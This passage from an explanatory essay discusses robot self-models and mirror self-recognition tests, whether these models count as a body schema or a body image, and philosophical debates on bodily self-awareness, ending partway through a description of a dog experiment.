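The choice was easier than TIAGo's in one respect, because one of the two candidates was always the robot and the system never had to answer that neither was. The system also matches postures rather than movements, and the researchers paired the simulated robots at random. It could not tell the robot from a second one that copied every pose, just as TIAGo could not tell itself from a synchronised partner.

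In this experiment, the system's labels determined which silhouettes were used to train the robot's self-model. To test how much correct labels mattered, the researchers deliberately swapped some of them. They scored the resulting models by the overlap between predicted and true silhouettes, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Correct labels | Overlap |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0.90 |
| 90 percent | 0.87 |
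| 70 percent | 0.72 |
| 60 percent | 0.52 |
| 50 percent | 0.11 |

The system's own labels worked as well as perfect ones. When more of the labels were wrong, a faint second body began to appear in the model where the other figure had stood. So a robot that learns its shape near other figures first needs a way to identify itself, although it does not need a model of its shape to do so.

Researchers have also returned to mirrors as a test, this time for software agents. *Body Discovery of Embodied AI* (2025) asked simulated agents to find both their own bodies and the reflections, and *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2026) tests whether an agent can infer a hidden feature of its body from a reflection and act on it. *MirrorBench* (2026) introduces another such test and criticizes earlier robot versions for simplifying the mirror test or supplying too much knowledge in advance. This criticism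 applies to both TIAGo and Nao. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) reports that a simple mirror can break ordinary robot control programs.

### Whether such robots explain anything about people

Gallup and the psychologist James Anderson have argued that programming a robot to show some features of self-recognition does not make its mechanisms "the same, similar, or even remotely related" to those of an animal. Lanillos and his colleagues quote this and largely accept it.

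*Building and Understanding the Minimal Self* (2021) develops the objection. The minimal self is the immediate experience of being a self, before any reflection, and researchers usually divide it into a sense of agency and a sense that one's body is one's own. Theories of the minimal self tend to specify a goal, such as reducing prediction error, but not how the brain reaches it. A robot's builders must choose one of many algorithms that reach the same goal, and these may behave quite differently when time or memory is limited. The paper adds that a robot is not a critical test of a theory if its builders test only the behaviour they designed it to produce. Hinz's robot and Nao are both open to this criticism.

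There is also evidence that prediction error only partly explains people's sense of agency. People feel less agency when an action is harder to select, even if its outcome is just as predictable. According to *Forced Yet Free*, they also revise their judgements of agency when they learn afterwards whether the action succeeded. A program that only compares predictions with observations would show neither effect.

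Researchers can use robots to test whether a proposed mechanism is sufficient to produce a behaviour. In *Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics*, Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska (2024) argue that putting a theory into a robot requires researchers to specify it fully, and shows whether it can produce the behaviour in a real body and setting. In *Prerequisites for an Artificial Self*, Hafner, Loviken and colleagues (2020) point out that researchers can also record everything a robot senses and all its internal states, which they cannot do with a person. Theories of the body schema and body image need this specification. In *Body Representations, Peripersonal Space, and the Self*, Hoffmann, Lanillos and colleagues (2020) describe the two terms as umbrella terms for observed phenomena, not names of identified mechanisms.

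Both sides can be right, because a mechanism that could produce a behaviour may not be the one that produces it in people. TIAGo can tell its reflection from an unsynchronised partner without knowing what it looks like. This is evidence that this particular task does not require a mental picture of oneself, but not that infants do it in the same way.

A robot would be better evidence about people if it predicted a human result that its designers had not used to tune it. Hinz's robot made one such prediction. Its drift rose sharply when the fake arm was only 10 cm away, a distance too short to test with the volunteers' apparatus. If people's drift does not rise at 10 cm, the formula is wrong.

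The "whole body" in these tests is also rather incomplete. Prescott and his colleagues note that few robots have skin all over and that almost none sense their internal condition, as people do when they feel hunger or a racing heart. It has therefore hardly been possible to test on a robot a theory that treats these feelings as central to the self.

### What the label "self" adds

A system can sort signals by source without having a self in any substantial sense. A phone on loudspeaker, for example, predicts how the sound from its speaker will reach its microphone and subtracts the prediction, so that the caller does not hear an echo. The phone separates sound it produced from other sound, but few people would say that it represents anything about itself.

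*Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self* (2021) describes a model that uses the reliability of its predictions to infer only a minimal, "non-experiential" form of "mineness" for a movement. Chen and his colleagues likewise define the self operationally, as the visible body whose shape changes in agreement with the robot's internal state. By that definition, another body that perfectly mimicked the robot could count as the robot's self.

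Whether a label has first-person content depends partly on how the robot uses it. A man who sees in a shop mirror that somebody's coat is caught in the door may feel sorry for the stranger, but when he realises that he is looking at himself, he pulls at his own coat. TIAGo labelled its reflection, but the label only ended the trial. Nao reached for its own face when it detected a mark, but without checking that the face in the mirror was its own. A robot that reached only after identifying the reflection as itself would come closer to the man in the shop. Its program would treat information about a body in the mirror as information about the body it controls.

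Even this would not require concepts. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) distinguishes a feeling of agency, which is nonconceptual and arises without reflection, from a judgement of agency, which a person makes afterwards and can apply to other people's actions as well as their own. TIAGo's program calculates only the probability that the movement is TIAGo's own. When that probability is low, the program can classify the movement as not TIAGo's, but it cannot attribute it to the robot standing opposite.

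## Whether a robot self-model is a body schema, a body image or neither

Roboticists have used both "body schema" and "body image" for fairly similar machines. Hoffmann and colleagues reviewed the four-legged robot of 2006 as an example of a body schema. When Columbia Engineering announced the 2022 arm, which learned its shape from five cameras, it began with a paragraph about body image. Yet both robots used their self-models to plan movements. Five features help distinguish the schema from the image in people: function, availability to report, format, time scale and attribution to oneself. In robots, some of these features suggest a schema and others an image.

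### The five features applied to robots

Function is the clearest way to judge whether a self-model is a body schema. If it is, making the model less accurate should make movement worse, as it did for Chen and Tan's simulated arm, which missed its targets by over three times as much when the model's joint axes were less accurate. But robots differ in when they use their models. The 2006 robot's program used a simulated body to search for a gait, and the robot then walked without using the simulation. Li and colleagues' system keeps using its model while the robot moves. This fits de Vignemont's narrower definition of the body schema better, because that definition requires the motor system to use the information to guide the movement.

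None of these robots can describe its body, but that is a poor reason to count availability to report as another feature favouring the schema. People find the contents of the schema hard to report although they can report much else, whereas a robot arm can't report anything. A fairer test is whether anything besides the motor controller uses the model. In the 2022 arm, the model also helped to detect damage, through a comparison of the predicted shape with the recorded one. Whether this feature favours the schema or the image remains open.

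The models differ in format. The 2019 Columbia network and Li's system both relate commands to movements, a sensorimotor format typical of a body schema. The 2006 robot's list of connected limbs is closer to the body structural description, and so to the body image. Yuhang Hu's camera-based model can both predict the robot's silhouette and guide its reach. The stroke patients JO and KE each lost one of two such abilities and kept the other, whereas a robot that used one model for both would probably lose them together.

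Time scale does not determine whether a robot's self-model is a body schema or a body image. Hoffmann (2020), in *Body models in humans, animals, and robots*, distinguishes a robot's body model, which contains lasting facts such as the length of the forearm, from its body state, which is its current posture. Robots and people both need the two to plan a reach. They do differ in which parts of the model can change. Metzinger (2008), in *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, describes AZ, a woman born without forearms or legs who had felt them for as long as she could remember. Part of the human body's layout may therefore be innate, while the 2006 robot's program had to infer how its limbs were connected. But AZ feels her phantom limbs, so they are evidence about the image at least as much as about the schema.

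The self-models fit the body schema on attribution to oneself, but mainly because they do not mark anything as the robot's own. After retraining, the 2022 arm's model included a stick that the researchers had attached, much as a person's schema can include a rake. The model did not mark any part, including the original links, as foreign or as the robot's own. The 2026 humanoid did label one silhouette as itself, but that label was used to select training images for the shape model and did not become part of the model.

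### The case for a body schema

Hoffmann and colleagues focused on the body schema in their 2010 review for three reasons. Researchers broadly agree that people have one, a representation for action has an obvious counterpart in a robot, and robots were not yet competent enough for a serious study of conscious representation. The last reason is about what roboticists could usefully study, so it isn't evidence about which kind of representation their robots had.

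Hoffmann and colleagues regard some models that control robots as better examples of a body schema than others. An industrial arm moves using equations that contain the lengths of its links, so its model meets the functional definition. But engineers measured and entered those lengths, and the arm needs little or no perception to use them. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore place such a model at the end of the range furthest from the biological body schema. They regard what Hersch and colleagues called a "subjective body schema" as closer to the biological one, because the robot's own sensors supply the values.

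Hersch's program started with the number and arrangement of a simulated humanoid's 24 joints, and learned their positions and orientations by watching the body through a camera. On a real humanoid, the same method incorporated a stick into the body model within two or three minutes. Sturm and colleagues' program started with less information about its robot arms. It worked out which parts of an arm were connected by using an outside camera to track markers on them as the arm moved. It could also adapt when a joint became blocked.

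These models are good candidates for a body schema because the robot learns them by acting, corrects them when predictions fail, and uses them to move. The first two properties are weaker evidence than they seem. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a baby who watches and touches herself may be acquiring a body image, if the process is mainly perceptual, though she is probably acquiring a schema at the same time because she is also moving. Errors can change a body image too, as the rubber hand illusion shows. The remaining evidence is that the robot uses the model to move, which is the functional criterion again.

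The word "subjective" also doesn't fit the camera-based models well. Hoffmann and colleagues object to engineered models partly because such models rely on information no animal could obtain. The 2022 arm saw itself from five calibrated viewpoints at once, which no animal can do.

Hoffmann and Longo (2022), in *Body Models in Humans and Robots*, make a more detailed comparison by looking at a task that people and robots share, locating a touch in space. The humanoid iCub has artificial skin over most of its body. When something touches its forearm, the program proceeds as follows:

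1. It looks up the position of the active skin sensor relative to the wrist.
2. It reads the joint angles.
3. It combines these angles with a kinematic model to find the position and orientation of the wrist relative to the waist.
4. It adds the sensor's position to the wrist's.

On the flat two-link arm, a sensor's location is simpler to measure from the elbow. Suppose a sensor lies 5 cm along the forearm, the upper arm is 30 cm long and the shoulder is at 0°. A touch on that sensor is at (0.30, 0.05) m when the elbow is at 90° and at (0.35, 0) m when the arm is straight, so the skin sensor alone cannot provide either position.

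Psychologists had independently proposed a similar scheme for people, with a map of the skin, a record of posture and a stored model of the body's size and shape. Hoffmann and Longo find the resemblance striking, but Hoffmann suspects that it exists partly because the psychologists' diagram follows a classical, step-by-step design that engineers also prefer. The schemes also differ in detail. Human proprioception is noisy and slow, so the brain probably supplements it with copies of motor commands and expectations about usual postures. A robot with fast and accurate joint sensors does not need these additions.

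The iCub's kinematic model came from its design drawings rather than from motor babbling. The comparison therefore shows that a robot and a person may need the same kinds of information to locate a touch. It is not evidence that a robot learning by itself would acquire anything like a human body schema.

### The case for a body image

The camera-based models look more like body images. The robot learns them from an outside view, engineers can display them as pictures, and they can run while the robot is still.

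Hoffmann takes up a suggestion by the philosopher Yochai Ataria that robots resemble Ian Waterman, who moves by watching his limbs. Robots, too, usually rely on vision for calibration and on an explicit, accurate model of the body, and they rarely have a sense of touch. In the abstract of their chapter, Hoffmann and Longo describe the robot's model as "body image taken to the extreme".

The parallel with Waterman is weakest on the points that make his case informative. He lost proprioception, but Hoffmann acknowledges that robots have an equivalent in their joint sensors. Gallagher and Cole's argument about Waterman depends on the constant attention his movements require, and there is no evidence of anything like that in a robot arm. If De Vignemont is right that even Waterman has a sensorimotor representation, then learning from cameras only changes the source of the information and does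 not turn a schema into an image.

A visual format does not make the content conceptual either. The 2022 network computes distances to the arm's surface without classifying anything as an arm or a forearm. It could still resemble the percept in the human body image, which is also nonconceptual.

The pictures of these models can also mislead. Lipson wanted to see how the robot "imagined itself", but he told Columbia Engineering that "you can't just peek into a neural network". His team struggled with several ways of visualising the network before the flickering cloud appeared. The cloud helped the researchers see the model, but the planning program needed only the distances that the network computed for particular points and would have worked just as well without the picture.

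Yuhang Hu's system is a partial exception because it generates silhouettes and compares them with photographs during training. But the program needed only the predicted position of the tip to reach for something.

### Running the model while the robot is still

A stronger argument for the body image starts from offline simulation, in which a program runs the self-model without moving the robot, as the 2006 robot's program did when it searched for a gait. If the body schema only steers movements as they happen, a model that works while the robot is still must be something else, and imagining one's body sounds like a use of the body image. Boyuan Chen makes a similar comparison in Columbia Engineering's announcement, where he asks readers to close their eyes and imagine how their bodies would move if they stretched out their arms or took a step backward.

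Imagined movement, however, is one of the standard tests of the schema in people. Schwoebel and Coslett asked patients to imagine or make finger movements, and to judge whether a pictured hand was left or right. Hoffmann and colleagues report that 13 patients failed these tests but performed normally on tests of the structural description and of knowledge about body parts. This pattern would be hard to explain if imagining a movement depended only on the body image. Chen's example is therefore at least as good evidence for a schema as for an image.

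Another, practical reason why a schema should work offline is that the program can then test a sequence of commands without moving the robot. To do this, it feeds each of a forward model's predictions back in as the next starting point. For instance, it can start with the two-link arm straight, predict where the hand will be after the elbow bends by 45°, and then predict from that posture what a turn of the shoulder will do. Metzinger (2013), in *Two Principles for Robot Ethics*, considers a body model that can be "taken offline" almost inevitable in a machine that plans.

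Offline simulation distinguishes these robots from machines that only react. Hoffmann reserves the word "representation" for something that can stand in for the body when the body cannot be used or sensed. A simulated body used to try out gaits meets this condition. A schema or an image might meet it too, so offline simulation cannot show whether a self-model is one or the other.

### The case for neither

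Hoffmann compares body representations on several scales, including explicit to implicit, centralised to distributed, and amodal to multimodal (an amodal model describes the body's geometry without reference to any one sense). On many of these scales, engineered robot models are at one end, followed by the human body image, the human body schema and, at the other end, whatever body representation the octopus has. The usual robot model is therefore closer to the image than to the schema, but more extreme than either.

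An octopus may need little stored information about its body to reach for a target, perhaps not even the length or exact position of its arm. A computer model of the arm suggests that the animal makes a bend in it, points the base at the target, sends the bend travelling outward, and stops it when the suckers touch something. This takes two angles for the base, a speed and a muscle force.

People represent much more of the body than that, but often inaccurately. In experiments that Hoffmann and Longo review, participants marked on a board where they felt the fingertips and knuckles of their hidden hand to be. They judged the hand to be too wide and the fingers too short, with the shortening increasing from the thumb to the little finger. The errors also depend on the task. When people used a picture of a hand to show where they had been touched on the back of the hand, they placed the touches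 too far towards the fingertips and the thumb. This error disappeared when they indicated the locations of the same touches by pointing on a board above the hand.

Hoffmann and Longo conclude that it remains unclear whether a single process serves all these tasks. They also warn that the hand nearly always lay flat on a table in such experiments, so little is known about how the errors change when the joints move. Still, it would be surprising if one accurate model of the hand produced such varied errors.

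A distorted model can still guide movement accurately. If the two-link arm's model makes both links 10 percent too long, at 0.33 and 0.22 m, and its camera program overestimates every distance by 10 percent, a cup at (0.30, 0.20) appears to be at (0.33, 0.22). The model computes a shoulder angle of 0° and an elbow angle of 90°, which bring the real hand exactly to the cup. Hoffmann notes that an animal's body representation only has to produce successful action, whereas engineers usually check a robot's model against its true dimensions.

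An explicit model built from equations can predict the result of a posture the robot has never adopted, and an engineer can inspect and repair it. But since every module relies on the model, a fault in one part of it affects them all. Animals have several overlapping representations, so an injured animal can often find another way to do a task.

These contrasts apply most strongly to models that engineers write by hand. The 2019 Columbia arm's model was implicit and not very precise. A similar iCub network learned from babbling which arm posture would bring the body into contact with an object in view, and Hoffmann places it nearer to the biological end of the explicit–implicit scale. However, Chen and Tan have since moved towards an explicit list of joint axes.

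Even the implicit networks are more centralised than the human system seems to be. If a robot used a single network to reach, avoid obstacles and locate touches, an error in the forearm's length would affect all three. But one experiment in people found no correlation between errors in locating touches and errors in judging the distance between two touches.

Whether this disqualifies the learned models depends on what "body schema" means. If the term refers to the function of supplying posture and limb sizes for movement, it doesn't matter whether one network or twenty brain areas perform it. If it refers to the human mechanism, hardly any robot has one. The human evidence best supports the functional definition, under which the learned models that control movement are body schemas. However, they are built differently from the human schema, and some of the camera-based models also contain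 the kind of spatial description that belongs to the body image in people.

### Gallagher's doubts about a stored model

Gallagher's later view that the schema is not a representation casts doubt on even this limited conclusion, because a description of the arm in a computer's memory could not then be a schema. The dispute is part of a wider one about how much the body itself explains. In *Metzinger's matrix*, Gallagher (2005) argued against Metzinger's claim that selves do not exist, holding that a self that arises in practical action and in dealings with other people is real. Alsmith and de Vignemont (2012), in *Embodying the Mind and Representing the Body*, ask whether body representations take over the explanatory role of the body, or whether some depend on it so closely that explanations using them also involve the body.

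This doubt applies easily to the 2006 robot, whose self-model was a simulated body that a program could save, run with the motors off, or send to another robot. A capacity that consists in sensors, muscles and nerves working together can't be separated from the body in this way. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who built walking machines without central models, made a related point about engineering when he said that the world is its own best model. Hoffmann adapts this to the octopus, saying that its body is its own best model.

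Li and colleagues' system comes closer to what Gallagher describes. It has no list of limbs or lengths, and it depends continually on the actual body because it works from a new image at every step. The network does store connection weights, but a person's motor skills must also leave some lasting trace in the brain. Hoffmann and Longo suggest that long-term body models "may not explicitly exist anywhere" and may consist only of patterns in the connections between neurons.

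The fact that a self-model is stored is therefore a weak reason to deny that a robot has a body schema. The better reason is that the model can replace the body when the body is absent. This counts much more against the 2006 robot, whose program planned on a simulated body, than against Li's system. If Gallagher is right, this ability to replace the body makes a self-model least like a schema, though it also makes the model most useful for planning.

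### Metzinger's three orders of embodiment

Metzinger avoids choosing between schema and image by asking how a system uses and experiences a model of its body. *Reply to Gallagher* (Metzinger, 2006), a response to criticism, distinguishes three orders of embodiment.

First-order embodiment is intelligent behaviour that comes from a physical body reacting to its surroundings, without explicit computation. His example is Tarry II, a six-legged walking machine. Second-order embodiment requires three things: 

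- Describing the system as one that represents things helps to explain its behaviour.
- It has a single, explicit and coherent representation of itself as an embodied agent.
- Its use of this representation helps to explain its intelligence.

Third-order embodiment adds conscious experience, so that the system feels itself to be a body. A person has all three orders when awake and loses only the third in dreamless sleep.

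Metzinger assigns the 2006 robot to the second order because it inferred its own structure, used the resulting model to walk, and revised that model when part of a leg was missing. He concludes from this example that a system can have a self-model without being alive or conscious and without having language or conceptual thought. He also thinks that self-models probably began as a way of organising movement, which would make the robot's model a rough counterpart of an early stage in evolution.

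The robot meets the first and third conditions fairly easily. Its program represented one leg as shorter, which explains why it chose a new gait. It is less clear that the robot meets the second condition. For most of the procedure the program had several competing models, and the one it finally used described a body, not an agent. Metzinger's account also suggests continuous self-modelling, but the program stopped once it had a model and resumed only after the researchers damaged the leg.

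Even if the robot belongs in the second order, it may not have a body schema. Metzinger writes that "having a body schema means having 2E", his abbreviation for second-order embodiment, but the reverse does not follow. A robot with an unconscious picture of its own shape could meet the same three conditions. His scheme is more useful for distinguishing both body schema and body image from conscious experience.

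To reach the third order, a system would need some of what its body model represents to become available throughout the system and appear to it as present now. Metzinger argues that a conscious machine with a stable model of its body could feel pain as its own, in a particular part of its body, which is one reason he opposes building machines that might suffer. He does not claim that a body model is enough to produce such feelings, and he allows that a machine with experiences might be indistinguishable from one without them. The 2006 robot's behaviour therefore could not prove that it lacked experience, although nothing in its design or behaviour needs experience to explain it.

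### What the developers mean by self-awareness

Lipson uses stronger language than Metzinger. "Self-modeling is a primitive form of self-awareness," he told Columbia Engineering, which describes the 2022 arm as part of his decades-long quest to give robots some form of self-awareness. He argues that a robot, animal or human with an accurate self-model functions better, makes better decisions and has an evolutionary advantage.

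This is a good argument for building self-models, but it concerns what they do, which Metzinger's third condition for second-order embodiment covers. It gives no reason to think that the arm is aware of anything. If "self-awareness" means only having and using a model of oneself, then the 2022 arm has it, and so did the walking robot of 2006. Readers will probably take the word to mean more than that, although Lipson calls the arm's self-awareness trivial compared with a person's.

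Chen's invitation to close one's eyes and imagine one's arms stretching out also combines a self-model with an experience. He describes the human "notion of self" as a self-model of how much of the space around us we fill and how that changes as we move, and the arm's network computes this too. But a reader who follows his instructions experiences imagining the movement, and the arm's success at avoiding a block is no evidence that it has any such experience.

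The term "self-image" has a similar problem. The announcement introduces body image using the examples of getting dressed and playing ball, in which the brain plans ahead so that a person does not bump into things, trip or fall over. Most psychologists would attribute this planning to the body schema, and it was also the purpose of the arm's model.

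## Why bodily self-awareness is said to fall short of concepts

Calling a robot's self-model a body schema leaves open whether it could ever amount to a thought. Some philosophers doubt that even a person's awareness of her own body does. A person can tell with her eyes closed that her legs are crossed and her left foot is cold. This awareness of one's own body from the inside, through proprioception, touch and balance, is called somatic self-awareness, though philosophers more often call it bodily awareness. What she learns is about her, but philosophers disagree about whether she needs a concept of herself to learn it and, if she doesn't, whether the experience represents her at all.

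### Why Evans thought that thoughts recombine

Evans bases the generality constraint on the separate abilities that go into a thought. Suppose the passenger can think about ten objects and understands ten properties. With these 20 abilities she can think 100 thoughts. Another creature might have 100 unconnected responses, one for each pairing of an object with a property. The two could look alike for a while, but if the passenger learns an eleventh property, she can think ten new thoughts at once, whereas the other creature must acquire ten new responses one by one. For Evans, only the passenger's kind of organisation counts as thought. He located this structure in the thinker's abilities and did not assume that thoughts consist of words or symbols in the head.

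Evans also defended "Russell's Principle", which holds that a person can think about a particular object only if she can distinguish it from all others. Grush, in *Understanding Evans*, describes this defence as a major theme of Evans's book. Evans's account relies on what he called fundamental identification, which *Self-Identification and Self-Reference* describes as conceiving of an object as an element of the objective order. For a cup, this depends on knowing what it is for the cup to be at a position in space. Someone who knows what it is for an object at any position to be cold can apply "cold" to a cup she has never come across. This helps explain how her thoughts can recombine so widely.

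Critics think Evans set too high a standard for thought. Tyler Burge accused him of over-intellectualising it, although Grush replies that Burge misreads Evans on several points. Sainsbury (2025) argues that Evans's idea of a "fundamental level of thought" is flawed. These disputes matter for "I" because Evans held thoughts about oneself to the same standard as thoughts about cups.

### "I" as one object among others

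Bodily awareness has an important place in Evans's account of "I". Schwenkler, in *The Objects of Bodily Awareness*, quotes a passage in which Evans writes that proprioception, balance and the senses of heat, cold and pressure each appear to produce judgements that are "immune to error through misidentification". The passenger could be wrong that her foot is cold, perhaps because a nerve is damaged. But if she feels from the inside that a foot is cold, there is no further question for her about whose foot it is. When she relies on sight, she might mistake her neighbour's crossed legs, reflected in the dark window, for her own.

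According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Self-Consciousness*, Evans thought that "I"-thoughts require a disposition to use bodily information and act on it. The information need not be arriving at that moment, so a patient who is numb all over from an anaesthetic can still think about herself.

Evans did not think this disposition was enough. A person who thinks "I" must also grasp that she is one object among many in an objective world, an idea he developed from P. F. Strawson's discussion of Kant. The generality constraint explains why. If "I am cold" expresses a thought, the thinker must be able to think of other people as cold, although she cannot feel their bodies from the inside. She must also be able to think of herself as having properties she cannot feel, as in Evans's examples "I was breast-fed" and "I shall die". To understand these thoughts, she has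 to think of herself as a human being with a past and a future, whom other people can see and talk about.

Evans held that bodily awareness supplies some of the evidence on which people base their "I"-thoughts, but that a creature with only bodily sensations could not yet think "I".

### Bermúdez's nonconceptual first person

José Luis Bermúdez thought that accounts of self-consciousness that start from "I" leave something unexplained. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science introduces the problem through Oedipus, who learned that the slayer of Laius would meet a terrible fate. Oedipus was the slayer of Laius, so he had learned something about himself without knowing that it was about himself. He would have expressed the missing knowledge as "I will meet a terrible fate." Explaining self-consciousness as the ability to use "I" in speech or thought is circular, because using "I" properly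 means referring to oneself knowingly, which already requires self-consciousness. Bermúdez called this circle the paradox of self-consciousness, which is also the title of his 1998 book.

His way out was to look for first-person content that does not depend on language or concepts. *Nonconceptual Self-Consciousness?*, a blog post by the philosopher Kristina Musholt, gives the three marks of self-conscious thought that he also found in somatic proprioception:

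- It refers to the subject, and not by accident. The receptors in a person's muscles and joints carry information about nobody else's limbs.
- It bears immediately on action. A walker who feels her foot slip shifts her weight without working out whose foot it is.
- It is immune to error through misidentification, as Evans had said.

Bermúdez found the same marks in visual perception. The psychologist James Gibson had argued that people always perceive themselves along with their surroundings. For example, a woman's own hand can never look as small to her as a hand across the street, because it is never more than an arm's length away. When she walks forward, the scene streams outward from the point she is heading toward. In both cases she gets information about herself through sight without having to think about herself.

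Bermúdez, in *The bodily self*, holds that primitive forms of self-consciousness extend throughout the animal kingdom, that newborn babies have some of them, and that the self-consciousness of adults who speak a language is built on them. Millière (2019), in *Self in Mind*, defends a related view of human experience. He argues that someone who feels a sensation in a body part is ordinarily already conscious of herself as the subject whose body part it is, and that this consciousness is nonconceptual.

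### Information about oneself without a representation of oneself

Musholt accepts that nonconceptual content exists and suggests that it is a form of knowing how to do things. But in *Self-consciousness and nonconceptual content* she argues that self-consciousness requires the subject to represent herself explicitly, and that nonconceptual content can provide at best implicit information related to the self.

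A thermometer on a kitchen wall illustrates the difference. Its reading gives the temperature of the kitchen, but no part of the reading stands for the kitchen. No part needs to, because the thermometer measures only the room it is in. The passenger's proprioception might work the same way. Its signals come only from her own limbs, so her nervous system can use them without a label that distinguishes her from other people.

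This objection uses one of Bermúdez's three marks against him, since he took immunity to misidentification as a sign of first-person content. Musholt's opponent could hardly deny that the thermometer is also immune, because it does not identify a room at all and so never mistakes another room for the kitchen. A similar difficulty arises for anyone who thinks that a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it. If bodily awareness can never be wrong about whose body it concerns, it is hard to see how it represents whose body it is. A defender of Bermúdez can reply that "I" certainly refers to someone, even though nobody who uses the word properly can pick out the wrong person with it.

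The computer scientists Anderson and Perlis raise a similar objection with a different argument in *The roots of self-awareness*. They discuss John Perry's story of following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that the bag was in his own cart. No description of that shopper could have stopped him unless he also knew that he himself fitted it. Anderson and Perlis conclude that nonconceptual self-representation cannot explain how people know such things, because it leaves unexplained what makes any representation, conceptual or not, a representation of oneself.

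Their own answer gives action a larger role than Musholt's objection does. They imagine a robot that is leaking oil and has stored the sentence "I am leaking oil". If its program treats "I" as the name of some robot to tow to the repair shop, it will search for a robot with that name. A symbol stands for the robot itself because of its connection to the parts of the program that move the robot. On this view, a close connection to action is part of what makes information first-personal, so it cannot be a reason to deny that the information is first-personal.

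Peacocke's degrees of self-representation make the disagreement more precise. Bermúdez and Millière need bodily awareness to go beyond degree 0 ("this leg is bent") to degree 1 (a nonconceptual "my leg is bent"). For Musholt, bodily awareness can carry information that the leg is the subject's own, but the "my" becomes explicit only when the subject forms a judgement. An account of bodily self-awareness therefore has to explain what turns "this leg" into "my leg".

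The philosopher M. G. F. Martin, whom Schwenkler also quotes, finds the answer in how sensations feel. An ache in the ankle feels as if it were in a part of one's own body, not just in somebody's ankle, and this is true even of an ache in a phantom limb. Martin's description is convincing, but the thermometer's defender could accept it and say that "own" enters only when people describe the ache. Another option is to say that experience contains a basic quality of "mineness". De Vignemont objects in *Mind the body (4) What kind of first-personal content?* that this seems to beg the question, and that philosophers should posit such a quality only after every attempt to explain it has failed. She tries to explain it by the special concern people have for their bodies, though she admits that other philosophers have questioned how concern for a body produces first-person content.

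Infants may move from degree 0 to degree 1 as they develop. In *Animal Self-Awareness*, DeGrazia suggests that a newborn who could feel pain before having any self-awareness would feel something that hurts, without being aware of herself as the one it hurts. He thinks that once she is aware of herself as a distinct being with such feelings, she will ordinarily also be aware that she is in pain. This fits Musholt's distinction but does not show that the later awareness has to be conceptual.

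### The confinement argument

These doubts suggest a broader argument against counting somatic self-awareness as conceptual, based on how narrow its range is:

1. Somatic self-awareness ascribes only bodily properties, such as being bent, warm or under pressure.
2. It ascribes them to only one body.
3. It serves only to guide action.
4. Conceptual abilities combine freely, as the generality constraint requires.
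5. Somatic self-awareness therefore does not recombine and is not conceptual.

Different philosophers support different parts of this argument. Evans and Martin both hold that bodily awareness concerns only the subject's own body, but Evans also treated this awareness as a basis for "I"-thoughts. *Self-concernment without self-reference* uses the generality constraint to defend what it calls the old orthodox view, that self-consciousness requires concepts of oneself. It leaves open the empirical question of how far infants and animals without language can knowingly refer to themselves. Its position is close to the conclusion of the confinement argument but does not depend on the claim that bodily awareness serves only action.

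Even if all its premises are true, the argument shows at most that the experience of having crossed legs is nonconceptual, not that the judgement "my legs are crossed" is. The narrow range of a sense limits what a person can learn from it directly, but not how she can use the concepts she applies to what she senses. Hearing informs people only about things that make sounds, yet they can use the concept of loudness in other thoughts. A deaf historian, for example, can think that a battle was loud. Similarly, a person may learn what it is to be cold partly by feeling her own feet and then apply the concept to a stranger's.

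The claim that bodily awareness ascribes only bodily properties is nearly right, but touch also gives people information about other things. A passenger who feels an armrest against her elbow feels both that the armrest is hard and that her elbow is under pressure. Philosophers also dispute whether awareness of one's body differs in kind from awareness of one's thoughts. In *Self-Consciousness, Ψ and Φ*, Serrahima adapts Bermúdez's terms to distinguish ownership of mental states from ownership of a body, and works towards a single account of both.

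The philosopher David Armstrong imagined a counterexample to the claim about one body. If some kind of wave connected one person to another's body, she might become aware of his limbs moving in much the same way as she is aware of her own. Evans's defenders answer that this would be a new sense, separate from ordinary proprioception. Schwenkler finds that answer adequate but thinks both sides have missed a more common mistake, in which a person is right about whose body it is but wrong about which part. A man may feel what seems to be his index finger moving and then find that it was his thumb, or someone may feel pressure on her thigh when the object is against her calf.

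Schwenkler considers two ways to save the view that bodily awareness has a single object. One is to treat the proprioception of each body part as a separate sense, so that no sense has more than one object. He sees no independent reason to accept this. The other is Martin's proposal that the body as a whole is the principal object, and that people feel the parts only as parts of it. Schwenkler replies that people describe what they feel in their hands, feet and shoulders, and may become aware of the whole body by being aware of its parts. He also contrasts bodily awareness with introspection, because a person can sensibly wonder which finger he felt move, but not which part of his mind he is introspecting.

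If Schwenkler is right, bodily awareness has many objects, all belonging to one body. This allows a limited kind of recombination. The passenger can feel that her foot is cold and her hand is under pressure, and on another occasion that her hand is cold and her foot is under pressure. But she cannot feel that her neighbour's foot is cold.

### Is bodily awareness only for action?

The premise that bodily awareness serves only action sounds most plausible if one has the body schema in mind. *The modal-modular model of animal self-representation* (Khvatov, 2026) treats the schema as the core of a basic level of self-representation that needs no conscious knowledge of oneself. Somatic self-awareness, however, is conscious. The patient JA could point to his arm while blindfolded but could not say where it was. His case is evidence that some information about the body serves action without reaching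 awareness, but not that the information people are aware of serves only action.

People often use what they feel for purposes other than movement. The passenger can report that her legs are crossed, infer that this is why her foot has gone numb, and remember it when a doctor asks about her circulation a week later. A defender of the confinement argument could reply that she is using her judgement here, and that the experience only prompted it. But an experience that prompts judgement serves judgement as well as action, so the premise is false as stated.

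Animals are harder to assess because they cannot report what they feel, but in one kind of experiment an animal must treat its own body as an obstacle. The task is based on an observation by the psychologist Jean Piaget. When researchers ask toddlers to hand over a blanket they are sitting on, those younger than about 18 to 24 months stay on it and eventually give up.

Lenkei, Faragó and colleagues adapted this task for pet dogs in *Dogs (Canis familiaris) recognize their own body as a physical obstacle* (2021). Each dog began on a 70 by 95 cm mat, and its owner stood in front of it and told it to pick up a toy and hand it over. In the test condition, the toy was fastened to the mat, so the dog could not lift it without getting off. In the main control condition, a hook held the toy to the ground at the edge of the mat, and getting off did not free it. The dogs could not tell by looking which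 condition they were in. They had four trials of each, and the researchers varied which condition came first.

The researchers first checked that each dog would hand over an unfamiliar object that was free to move. Then an experimenter tugged the mat under the dog's feet six times to see whether the movement alone would make it step off. They started with 54 dogs and excluded five that would not hand over the object, five that stepped off the tugged mat, six that pulled the anchored toy out of the ground, and six for technical reasons such as inattention.

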